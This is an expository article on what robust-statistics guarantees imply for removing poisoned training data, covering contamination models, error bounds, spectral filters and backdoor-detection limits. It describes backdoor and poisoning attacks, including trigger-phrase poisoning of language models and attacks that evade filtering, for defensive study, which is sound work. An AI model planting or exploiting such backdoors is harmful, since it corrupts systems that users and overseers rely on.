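# What robust estimation guarantees about removing poisoned training data

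## How does estimating clean statistics differ from finding poisoned points?

In a data poisoning attack, an adversary adds their own examples to a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model behaves, at least sometimes, as the adversary wants. Several defences clean the training set using algorithms from robust statistics. Since the 1960s, statisticians in this field have studied how to estimate simple properties of a population, such as its average, when a small part of the data is wrong in some unknown way. The algorithms come with proofs about how accurate the estimated average is. A person cleaning a training set wants the poisoned examples removed, and a proof that the average is accurate does not automatically show that they have been.

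### Poisoning, backdoors and representations

NIST, the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks on machine learning by what they damage (NIST, 2025). An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance, and ordinary metrics usually reveal it. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack adds behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. NIST lists BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

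A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which it gives the adversary's chosen answer. Its clean risk is its expected loss on inputs from the clean distribution, though experimenters usually report accuracy on test inputs without the trigger instead. The adversary wants a high attack success rate and an unchanged clean risk, so routine testing can miss a backdoor.

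Language models are also vulnerable to poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Other backdoors are harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the reinforcement-learning stage, though each run used a single random seed.

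To apply statistics to images or documents, a defender first uses a trained network to convert each input into a vector. This vector, called the input's representation, lists the network's d internal activations at a chosen layer. The mean of a set of representations is their average, coordinate by coordinate. Their variance along a unit vector v measures their spread in that direction. It is the average squared distance between their projections onto v and the projected mean. The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance in every direction, since the variance along v equals vᵀΣv.

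Poisoned points that are shifted in one direction change both the mean and the variance of the data. Let Δ be the difference between the mean of the clean points and the mean of the poisoned points, and let ε (epsilon) be the poison's share of the data. The poison then moves the overall mean by ε‖Δ‖ and adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. With 5% poison at a distance of 10, the mean moves by 0.5 while the variance grows by 4.75. Most of these defences rely on a filter, an algorithm that repeatedly finds a direction with unusually large variance and removes or down-weights the points that lie far out in it.

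### The running example

Suppose 5,000 training images are all labelled "bird". Of these, 4,750 are clean, meaning they come from the distribution the defender intended. The other 250 are poison, pictures of aeroplanes with one altered pixel. The contamination fraction ε, the largest share of the training points that the adversary may control, is 250/5,000 = 0.05.

This simplifies experiments that Tran, Li and Mądry reported in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 poisoned images to the target label without deleting any images, so poison made up 4.76% of that label's 5,250 images and about 0.5% of the whole training set. The per-label figure is the relevant one because their defence examined each label separately. With 250 poisons, the attack success rate ranged from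 74.2% to 99.8% across the ResNet attacks they tabulated, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92 to 93%, about the same as with a clean training set.

Their defence found a strong signal in the later layers of the network but no usable one in the raw pixels. NIST has since reported that it does not work against backdoors in malware classifiers when the adversary leaves the labels correct. Bahng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, that the filter guarantees nothing once the poison has distorted the representation.

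### What the adversary may do

Any guarantee depends on a contamination model, which states what the adversary can do. In Huber's 1964 model, each training point comes with probability 1 − ε from the clean distribution D and with probability ε from a distribution N that the adversary chooses, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN. The adversary can only add points and must choose N without seeing which clean points were drawn. Under this model, the number of poisoned points in the running example is random, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of about 15.

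The strong contamination model gives the adversary much more. Nature first draws 5,000 clean images. The adversary inspects all of them, deletes any 250, and puts 250 points of any kind in their place. Bahng and Zhang also let the adversary know the defender's algorithm and compute without limit, and they call this a natural model of a data-poisoning attack. It is strictly stronger than Huber's, as *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) notes, so a guarantee proved against it carries over. (The names need care. Bahng and Zhang themselves use "Huber contamination" as another name for the strong model.)

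A third adversary falls between these two. It can both add and delete, but it changes the distribution without seeing the sample. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that this amounts to letting the adversary pick any distribution within total variation distance ε of D and giving the defender data drawn from it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

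The adversary in the CIFAR-10 experiments had access to the training data and knew the network's architecture and training method, but only added images. The strong model allows the adversary to do more than this, so it covers those attacks.

ε must always be below one half, because an adversary with half the data can make two different clean distributions produce the same sample. Most theorems also assume that the defender knows ε. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), not knowing ε usually matters little, but one exception is when the covariance is also unknown. Someone cleaning a scraped dataset is likely to know neither ε nor the covariance.

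### What an error bound guarantees

An error bound for the mean guarantees that, with high probability, ‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ B(ε), where μ is the mean of the clean distribution and μ̂ is the estimate. The bound holds for every choice of poison that the contamination model allows.

Without poison, the average of n points from a Gaussian with identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction) misses μ by about √(d/n). For 5,000 images and a representation of 64 coordinates, that is roughly 0.11, and more data would shrink it towards zero. Poison creates a minimum error that no amount of data removes. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives this argument. Let X and Y be two possible clean distributions at total variation distance 2ε or less. An adversary who may add and delete points can turn data from either one into data from the half-and-half mixture of X and Y. The estimator receives the same data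 in both cases and returns the same answer, so in one case it misses the true mean by at least half the distance between their means. The minimum error therefore depends on how far apart the means of two distributions that close can be, which depends on what the defender assumes about the clean data.

Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian with identity covariance. Two such Gaussians at total variation distance 0.10 have means about 0.25 apart, so at ε = 0.05 no estimator can guarantee an error below about 0.126. The Tukey median, the point that lies deepest in the data when viewed from every direction, gives an explicit upper bound. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) proves that, for ε below 1/6 and a very large sample, its error is at most Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 3ε), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. At ε = 0.05 this bound is 0.385. Both bounds grow in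 proportion to ε when ε is small, which is what "error of order ε" means.

Sub-Gaussian data can have any shape as long as their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Two such distributions can differ only in a fraction ε of their mass, about √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the centre, so that their means differ by about ε√log(1/ε) standard deviations. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) cites a claim that the √log(1/ε) factor cannot be removed, and *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) derives it from this tail argument. Some papers state the same rate as a squared error, ε² log(1/ε).

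The weakest of the usual assumptions is bounded covariance, which requires only that the variance be at most σ² in every direction. Applied to the running numbers, an example from Bahng and Zhang with σ = 1 has 4,750 points at 0 and 250 points at 1/√0.05, about 4.47. The clean data may all sit at 0, in which case the adversary put in the other 250 points. Or the clean distribution could have a 5% chance of producing 4.47, and the adversary did nothing. The assumption permits this second distribution because its variance is 0.95. The true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.224 in the second, so the best possible error is of order σ√ε.

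| Assumption on the clean points | Best possible order of error | At ε = 0.05, with the constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | ε | 0.050 |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.087 |
| Covariance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.224σ |

The right-hand column is only useful for comparison, since the true constants differ (the Gaussian bounds above were 0.126 and 0.385, not 0.05). For representations of bird photographs, the last row is the safest to rely on, because there is no reason to think these vectors follow a Gaussian with identity covariance. A guarantee that assumes they do may not apply to the defender's data.

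These rates are hard to reach in practice in high dimensions. In one dimension, the ordinary median achieves order ε for a Gaussian. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error of order ε√d. For 1,024 coordinates, that is 1.6 with the constant again at 1. The Tukey median avoids the factor √d, but computing it is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In 2016, researchers published the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not grow with d. Diakonikolas and Kane show that such algorithms reach the sub-Gaussian and bounded-covariance rates in the table, even against the strong adversary. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives an efficient estimator that reaches the Gaussian rate against an adversary who sees the clean points before choosing the outliers.

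The sub-Gaussian row also relies on the assumption of identity covariance. *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) cites a 2023 remark that no polynomial-time algorithm was known to reach that rate for general sub-Gaussian data with unknown noise. It also cites a 2024 algorithm that comes close when the covariance is unknown, with a squared error of ε^(2−2/t), where t is the number of moments that can be efficiently certified as bounded.

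### A vector or a set of points

A robust estimator takes in 5,000 representations and returns one vector. For example, the Tukey median of the bird images is a location in the representation space, and it carries no information about whether image 3,117 is poison. A poison filter takes in the same representations and returns a list of images to keep. We measure the estimator's error as a distance, ‖μ̂ − μ‖, and the filter's error as the number of images it wrongly keeps or removes.

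People confuse estimating clean statistics with finding poisoned points because popular algorithms do the first by attempting the second. A filtering algorithm estimates the mean by discarding suspicious points and averaging the rest, so it also produces a set of kept points. The theorem is about the average, not about which points the algorithm keeps. Diakonikolas and Kane say explicitly that an estimator need not detect every outlier, only the "consequential outliers" that can move the mean by much. Poisoned points that barely move the mean may stay, and no method could distinguish some of them from clean data.

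Perfect detection doesn't give a perfect estimate either. Suppose the clean representations are Gaussian with variance 1, and the strong adversary replaces the 250 images furthest out in one direction with poisoned ones. A flawless filter removes all 250 poisoned images and keeps the 4,750 remaining clean ones. The average of their representations still misses the true mean by about 0.109, because the filter cannot restore the clean images that the adversary deleted. This error is close to the floor of 0.126 that applies to any estimator.

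A defender therefore has to track quantities that the error bound leaves out, including the remaining poison, r, which is the share of kept points that are poison, and the amount of clean data discarded. Raising the removal budget, the number of points the defence deletes, tends to lower r but discard more clean data. Tran and colleagues set their budget at one and a half times the assumed number of poisons, which is 375 images in the running example. If 240 of the 375 are poison, ten poisons stay among the 4,625 kept images, so r is about 0.22%, and 135 clean images are lost. If the filter catches all 250 poisons, r is zero, but 125 clean images are still lost.

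The defender also needs to know the clean risk and attack success rate of the model trained on the kept points. Neither can be calculated from r alone. Ten poisons out of 4,625 might have no effect, or might be enough for the trigger to work, depending on the attack and on how the network learns. Tran and colleagues therefore retrained their network after each removal and measured its accuracy on clean and triggered images, as well as counting the poisons left.

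## Why can an accurate estimate leave the poison unidentified?

An estimator can come close to the clean mean even when no algorithm could identify the poisoned points. This happens because two different clean distributions, each with its own poison, can produce exactly the same data. Their means are nearly equal, so one estimate can be accurate for both, even though the points to delete are completely different.

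### Two clean distributions, one dataset

Diakonikolas and Kane give this argument for Huber's model, where the adversary only adds points. Take two Gaussians with the same variance whose means differ by an amount of order ε, and call their densities p_A and p_B. The adversary can choose poison distributions N_A and N_B so that

(1 − ε)p_A + εN_A = (1 − ε)p_B + εN_B.

An algorithm that receives data from this mixture cannot tell which Gaussian is the clean one. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives ε/(1 − ε) as the largest total variation distance between the two clean distributions at which this can happen. At exactly that distance, the poison distribution N_A can put points only where p_B is larger than p_A, in proportion to the gap, and N_B can do the reverse. Both mixtures then have the density (1 − ε)·max(p_A, p_B).

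With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 are this far apart when their means differ by 0.132, so the two possible clean means can be −0.066 and +0.066. The average counts in a dataset of 5,000 points are as follows.

| Clean distribution | Points below 0 | Points above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.066 | 2,500 clean | 2,250 clean, 250 poison |
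| Mean +0.066 | 2,250 clean, 250 poison | 2,500 clean |

The mixture is symmetric about 0, so its median is 0. A defender who reports 0 is wrong by 0.066 in either case, and no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. (The minimum of 0.126 given earlier was higher because that adversary could also delete points.) But the defender cannot tell whether the 250 poisons lie above 0 or below it, and more data from the same mixture would not help.

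Suppose the defender knows the clean mean, −0.066, and the exact distribution of the poison. All the poison must be above 0, but most points above 0 are still clean. The probability that a point at position x is poison is 1 − e^(−0.132x), which is 12% at x = 1 and 23% at x = 2. It passes 50% only beyond x = 5.25, and a dataset of this size will almost never contain such a point. If the defender deletes 250 points, the best choice is the 250 largest, but only about 60 of them would be poison. Deleting them would reduce the remaining poison, r, from 5% to about 4%.

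A filter would probably delete nothing. The mixture's variance is 1.05, compared with 1 for clean data, so any filter with a stopping threshold above 1.05 returns the unfiltered average, which is accurate. In high dimensions too, the efficient estimator in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* comes within a factor of √2 of the best possible error when only the mean is unknown.

### Poison at the same distance as clean points

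In one dimension, the poison is hard to identify because the two Gaussians overlap. In high dimensions, poisoned points can all be far from the clean mean and still go unidentified, because the clean points are far from it too. If the clean representations are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d directions, a typical one lies about √d from the mean. For 1,024 dimensions that distance is 32, and more than 99% of clean points lie in a thin spherical shell between 30 and 34 from the mean.

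The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* uses this shell to explain why deleting far-away points isn't enough. A defender can safely delete anything more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median, here a distance of 320, which removes extreme values and very few clean points. But lowering the cutoff to 32 would delete much of the clean data, so an adversary can place poison at 32 and get it past any safe cutoff.

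How far this poison moves the mean depends on whether the points share a direction. If all 250 poisoned points lie in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.05 × 32 = 1.6. If each lies in its own random direction, they mostly cancel. The average of 250 such vectors has a length of about 32/√250, or 2.0, so the mean moves by only about 0.1. That is less than the error of about 0.45 that random variation alone would cause with 5,000 clean points in 1,024 dimensions.

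Diakonikolas and Kane note that it may be impossible to distinguish randomly scattered poison from clean points, even with unlimited computation. In the extreme case, the adversary draws the poisoned representations from the clean Gaussian, so they don't differ statistically from the clean ones. A large separation Δ would make removal possible, but Δ is only about 2 here, even though every poisoned point is 32 away.

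This doesn't matter for estimating the mean, because poison that moves the mean far also inflates the variance in that direction. In the example with all the poison in one direction, the variance there rises from about 1 to about 50. An algorithm can find this direction by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the direction in which the data vary most. Poison in random directions adds almost nothing to the variance in any one direction, because its squared length of 1,024 is spread across 1,024 directions.

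This is why estimators target only "consequential outliers", which matter because together they pull the mean in the same direction. The textbook chapter calls such a group a "conspiracy" of outliers.

But "consequential" here describes only an effect on the mean. The representation of an aeroplane image with a trigger and the label "bird" may hardly affect the mean, and the network can still learn from the image's pixels and label.

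### Why perfect removal still leaves an error

An estimate can also be inaccurate even when the poison is identified perfectly. The flawless filter in the earlier example still had an error of 0.109, all of it from the clean images that the adversary had deleted. For a Gaussian, the most extreme 5% in one direction average 2.06 standard deviations from the mean, so losing them shifts the average of the rest by 0.05 × 2.06/0.95.

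Heavier tails increase the loss. If the defender assumes only bounded covariance, deleting a share ε of the points can shift the mean by up to σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is 0.229σ at ε = 0.05. The worst case resembles the earlier example, with 95% of the points at 0 and 5% far out. If an adversary deletes the far points, only zeros remain, so even a flawless filter gives an estimated mean of 0.

Without an assumption about the distribution's tails, there is no limit on the error in the estimated mean. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which a share ε of the probability sits exactly at the mean, and no other single value has positive probability. Without an adversary, the defender can find the mean by waiting for a value to appear twice. An adversary who deletes those repeated values removes all information about the mean.

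*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) proves more generally that if an algorithm can learn a class of distributions from clean samples, another algorithm can learn it after an adversary has added points. It also proves that this is not true for some classes when the adversary can remove part of the distribution.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested estimators on Gaussian data with identity covariance after some points had been deleted. No robust estimator did better than the plain average of the remaining points, and median-of-means, a standard method, did notably worse. The damage was limited because the error from deletion has a strict upper bound for a Gaussian, while added points can pull a plain average any distance.

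Whether deletion matters in practice depends on the attack. Tran and colleagues only added images, so removing all the poison would have restored their original training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack as one that alters existing training examples, which also removes the originals. The extra error arises when the adversary chooses those examples deliberately, because if it picks them at random, the remaining clean examples have about the same mean as before.

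### Backdoors as ordinary features

The arguments above assume that the clean points are Gaussian, or at least have limited variance. Nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of clean photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without such a description, backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. They support this with examples but do not prove it.

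In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each altered training image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, with the correct label.

In another example, an ImageNet classifier was trained on unmodified data. Adding a tennis ball to a test image was enough to make it predict "tennis ball", because it had learned that association from the training images. A defence that deletes any training images from which the model learns this kind of shortcut will delete genuine photographs of tennis balls.

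*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for natural counterparts of known backdoor attacks in models trained only on clean data, and found them for most of the attacks. So a backdoor-like response is not, on its own, evidence that a model was poisoned. Some attacks are still easy to spot, since anyone who looks at a picture of an aeroplane labelled "bird" can see the error.

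*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on detecting only whether a training set contains any backdoored examples. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. This holds even when the detector is given the exact clean distribution and the clean and backdoored distributions must be far apart, with any small overlap allowed.

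When the number of possible inputs is finite, a universal detector needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10^7,398 possible images, so the detector would need roughly 10^3,699 training images.

This theorem is about detecting whether a dataset contains any poison, rather than identifying the poisoned points. But a method that reliably flagged poisoned images, and flagged nothing in clean datasets, would also detect poison, so the theorem rules out such a method if it has to work against every attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings, and show that it is always possible when the clean and backdoored distributions do not overlap.

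### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

A defence therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that existing defences already make such assumptions, often without stating them. Filters on representations assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations, but an adversary who knows this can design poison that violates the assumption. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but some triggers, such as a pasted hat, are large.

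They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. A model's output on an example measures how strongly it favours the example's given label. For a given feature, let g(k) be the average output on unseen examples with the feature, taken over models whose training subset contains exactly k examples with it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from adding one more training example with the feature.

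Suppose the dataset contains p poisoned images and each subset includes a fraction α of the data. The assumption is that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger by at least δ than every other feature shared by exactly p images.

The defender does not know the trigger, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate the strength of all features at once. They use datamodels, which are linear approximations that predict a model's output on one image from the list of images the model was trained on. They prove that if the approximation error is small enough compared with δ, the p images with the greatest combined strength are exactly the poisoned ones. Unlike a bound on the mean, this result identifies individual images.

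The proof covers an ideal version of the method. That version needs the value of p, which a defender would not know, and an exact solution to an NP-hard search problem. The actual algorithm tries ten values of p, runs an approximate search 1,000 times for each, and deletes the images that appear most often in the results.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a successful backdoor must have a low g(0) and a high g(p), so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the steep rise may not occur at αp, and some natural feature may be stronger than the backdoor. They reply to the second problem that a stronger feature would make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove whatever most easily manipulates the model, but less helpful if the aim is to remove the adversary's images,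 since the defence might delete useful clean data instead. Their own example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, for which a few extra pictures quickly improve accuracy.

### How the assumption held up in tests

The first gap appeared in their own experiments, which tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small networks for each. They used AUROC to measure how well estimated strength ranked poisoned images above clean ones. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. It was at least 97% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the other, in which 5% of the training images were poisoned and had their labels changed.

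That attack worked very well. A random half of the dataset already contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets containing 30% of the dataset raised the AUROC to 99.34%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose this because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which was right.

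After this repair, their defence worked in all eight settings. They deleted the top-scoring 10% of the training set (20% in the repaired case) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When only 1.5% of the data was poison, at least 85% of the deleted images must have been clean, so the method stopped the backdoors without identifying the poison precisely.

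Defences based on other assumptions also did well in the same comparison. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poison does not improve accuracy on clean data, gave higher accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight settings, but only 71% in the last. The defence from Tran and colleagues left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or below in three of the four attacks that changed labels.

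Strength here means influence on the trained model, not how visible the trigger is. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that a more visible trigger can have less influence. In its theory of linear classifiers, attack success peaks at a finite trigger size and then declines, and experiments with a ResNet-18 network showed the same pattern. *RPP* (2026) bases its guarantee on trigger size instead, certifying detection only above a stated minimum. It reports that smaller triggers usually have low success rates, which is similar to Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a backdoor must be strong to work.

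Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that an effective backdoor is always easy to trace. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) tested two detectors that look for separation in representations. With less poison or fainter triggers, average AUC (the same measure as AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.98 to 0.731 in one comparison and 0.685 in the other. These attacks were weak, so the results are consistent with the view that detection depends on attack strength.

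*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests a harder case by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with a different trigger for each class. The attack succeeded almost every time, but standard influence-based methods performed poorly at finding the training images responsible. This does not directly refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because the methods were used to trace individual test predictions rather than to search the whole dataset for one strong feature. It does show that a backdoor can strongly affect a model even when common influence measures fail to locate its source.

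*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on language models whose poison a defender cannot filter out even when they know exactly how the adversary inserted it.

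## What does a filter promise about the points it removes?

A filter removes some clean points along with the poison, because they also lie far out in the direction it examines. Several theorems bound this loss. For 5,000 bird images with 250 poisons, the bounds range from fewer than 125 clean images to 2,250, depending on what the defender assumes about the clean data and how the filter removes points.

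### Stability

The theorems rely on a property called stability. A set of clean points is stable if deleting any small fraction of it barely changes its mean and covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set S (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if two conditions hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that keeps at least a share 1 − ε of S:

- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is between −δ and δ;
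- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The first condition keeps the mean of the remaining points within δ of μ. The second keeps their variance close to 1 in every direction, which assumes the defender has scaled the representations so that clean points have a variance of about 1.

In a very large Gaussian sample with ε = 0.05, deleting the most extreme 5% on one side moves the mean by 0.109, as in the flawless-filter example. Deleting the 2.5% furthest out on each side lowers the variance from 1 to 0.759, a drop of 0.241. A δ of 0.11 covers both changes, because 0.11 exceeds the shift in the mean and δ²/ε = 0.242 exceeds the drop in variance. In general, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, which is also the order of the best possible error under that assumption. Reaching this δ takes on the order of d/ε² points. With 64 coordinates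 that is 25,600 before any constant factor, so a defender with 5,000 images should expect a larger δ.

If the defender assumes only bounded covariance, the clean sample may not be stable. For example, a clean distribution in 64 dimensions might return a vector of length 566 in a random direction with probability 1 in 5,000, and the zero vector otherwise. Its variance is 1 in every direction. A sample of 5,000 points has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the long vectors, and a single one raises the sample's variance in its own direction to about 64.

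*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* proves that such a sample still contains a large stable subset with high probability. The subset leaves out a fraction of the points of order ε, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Its δ is of order √ε when the sample is large enough. Such a subset is enough to estimate the mean, but the theorems guarantee nothing about the clean points outside it, which they treat the same as poisoned points.

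### The certificate lemma

If a dataset was made by corrupting a share ε of an (ε, δ)-stable set, with ε at most 1/3, the defender can check its average without knowing which points are poison. The defender computes the largest variance of the dataset in any direction. If this is at most 1 + λ, then by the certificate lemma the average is within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean.

To prove it, split the data into a share 1 − ε of clean points and a share ε of poison, whose means differ by Δ. The variance of the whole dataset in the direction of Δ is

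(1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (poison variance) + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².

By assumption this sum is at most 1 + λ. The poison's variance cannot be negative. The clean variance is at least 1 − δ²/ε − δ², where the last term appears because variance is measured around the remaining clean points' own mean instead of μ. This leaves limited room for the third term:

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ 1 + λ − (1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε − δ²).

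Since δ is at least ε, the product ε‖Δ‖ is at most of order δ + √(ελ). The remaining clean points have a mean within δ of μ, and the poisoned points shift the overall mean away from that clean mean by exactly ε‖Δ‖. Adding the two distances gives the lemma.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.11, this calculation bounds the error at 0.23 if the largest variance is 1, 0.37 if it is 2, and 0.85 if it is 11.

The lemma's proof only needs the clean variance not to be too small. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* points out that filters also need the other half of the condition, that the clean variance is not too large. Otherwise the clean points might cause a large variance in some direction, and removing the points far out in that direction would discard clean data. The lemma also applies to an unfiltered dataset, so a filter can stop once the variance is low enough, even if poison remains.

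### The filter, step by step

The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) describes a filter that lowers the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them outright. Every point starts with the same weight, which we can call 1. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance matrix, and find the top eigenvector v, the direction of largest variance.
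2. If the variance along v is no more than the stopping threshold ν, stop and return the weighted mean.
3. Otherwise, give each point x a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along v, (v·(x − mean))².
4. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − (its score)/(the largest score), and return to step 1.

The point with the largest score loses all its weight, so every round removes at least one point. A point half as far from the mean along v loses a quarter of its weight.

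An invented dataset has 40 points in two dimensions. Two are poison, so ε is again 0.05. Nine clean points are at each corner of the square (±1, ±1), and the other two clean points are at the origin. The poison points are at (50, 0) and (30, 0). The threshold ν is 11.

At the start, the average is (2, 0). The variance is 81.9 horizontally and 0.9 vertically, so v is horizontal. The poison at 50 has a score of 48² = 2,304 and loses all its weight. The poison at 30 scores 28² = 784 and keeps 66% of its weight. The clean points score 1, 4 or 9, and each loses at most 0.4% of its weight.

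The horizontal average is now 0.51, and the largest variance is 16.1, still above 11. In the second round the remaining poison has the largest score, about 869, and loses the rest of its weight. The variance falls to 0.95 and the filter stops.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal average | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0.003 |
| Largest variance | 81.9 | 16.1 | 0.95 |
| Weight of the poison at 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
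| Weight of the poison at 30 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Total weight of the 38 clean points | 38 | 37.92 | 37.87 |

The 38 clean points lost a combined 0.13 of one point's weight, while the poisoned points lost two points' weight. Every clean point lost a little, because none had a score of exactly zero.

### Why the poison loses more weight

In each round, a group of points loses weight in proportion to the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the point's current weight. The clean points therefore lose less weight than the poisoned points if they contribute less than half of the sum over all points. That sum, averaged over the dataset, is the largest variance V.

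The clean points' part has two sources. One is their own variance, which the University of Washington notes assume to be at most 2 in every direction. The other is the squared distance between the clean mean and the current weighted mean, which a version of the certificate lemma limits. Together they give this condition for the poison to lose more weight:

2 + 2ε(2 + √V)²/(1 − 2ε)² < V/2.

At ε = 0.05 this condition holds whenever V is above 10.97, so a threshold of 11 works for the bird images. The notes state their theorem for every ε up to 0.1 with the same threshold, but that appears to be a mistake, because at ε = 0.1 the condition holds only when V is above about 75. A defender who expects 10% poison therefore needs a much higher threshold or a tighter proof. With a high enough threshold, the proof works for ε up to about 0.134.

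The clean points lose less weight than the poisoned points in every round, so they also lose less in total. The poisoned points have only 250 points' worth of weight to lose, so the clean points lose less than 250 points' worth, a fraction ε of the dataset. This limit is deterministic, so it holds on every run if the assumptions are true.

Under the strong contamination model, the adversary can also delete up to 250 of the original 5,000 clean points. After these deletions and the filter's removals, the equivalent of more than 4,500 original clean points remains.

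The filter's guarantee depends on the assumption about clean variance. Suppose a dataset contains no poison, but its points have a variance of 20 in one direction. With a threshold of 11, the filter will start removing weight, all of it from clean points. A defender who does not know how spread out clean representations normally are cannot tell whether this is happening. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* notes that essentially the same algorithm and analysis work when the defender does not know the variance scale, but the guarantee still requires most of the clean points to form a stable set at some scale.

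### Lowering the stopping threshold

A threshold of 11 is high for a defender who knows that the clean variance is about 1. According to the certificate lemma, a lower threshold would give a more accurate mean. But with the scores used so far, it could also make the filter remove more clean weight than poison.

For example, suppose all 250 poisoned points lie four standard deviations from the clean mean in one direction, and the clean points are Gaussian. The variance in that direction is 1.71 and the average moves by 0.2. The clean scores add up to about 4,940 and the poison scores to 3,610, because each clean score is small but there are 19 times as many clean points. A filter with a threshold of 1.5 would therefore remove about 1.4 units of clean weight for each unit of poison weight.

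*Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* fixes this by setting every score to zero except the largest ε|T|, where |T| is the number of points in the dataset. In the example, only the 250 points furthest from the average would keep a score, and about one of them would be expected to be clean. The textbook chapter proves that if δ and ε/δ are small enough, clean points hold at most half the total of these scores whenever the largest variance is above 1 + 8δ²/ε. The proof requires stability but assumes nothing further about tails, so the chapter calls this method "universal filtering".

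### A stronger promise for Gaussian data

When the clean points are Gaussian with a known covariance, the defender knows how many to expect far from the mean. The basic filter uses this to delete whole batches of points.

Its proof assumes that in every direction, the share of clean points more than 2t + 2 from the mean is at most e^(−t²/2). At t = 3, this allows at most 1.1% of the clean points to lie more than 8 away, or about 55 out of 5,000. The filter looks for a distance at which the data contain more than four times as many points as the limit allows. For t = 3 that means more than 222 points. If it finds them, it deletes them all, knowing that at most about a quarter are clean. (The actual cutoff is slightly further out, because the filter measures distance from the average of the contaminated data.)

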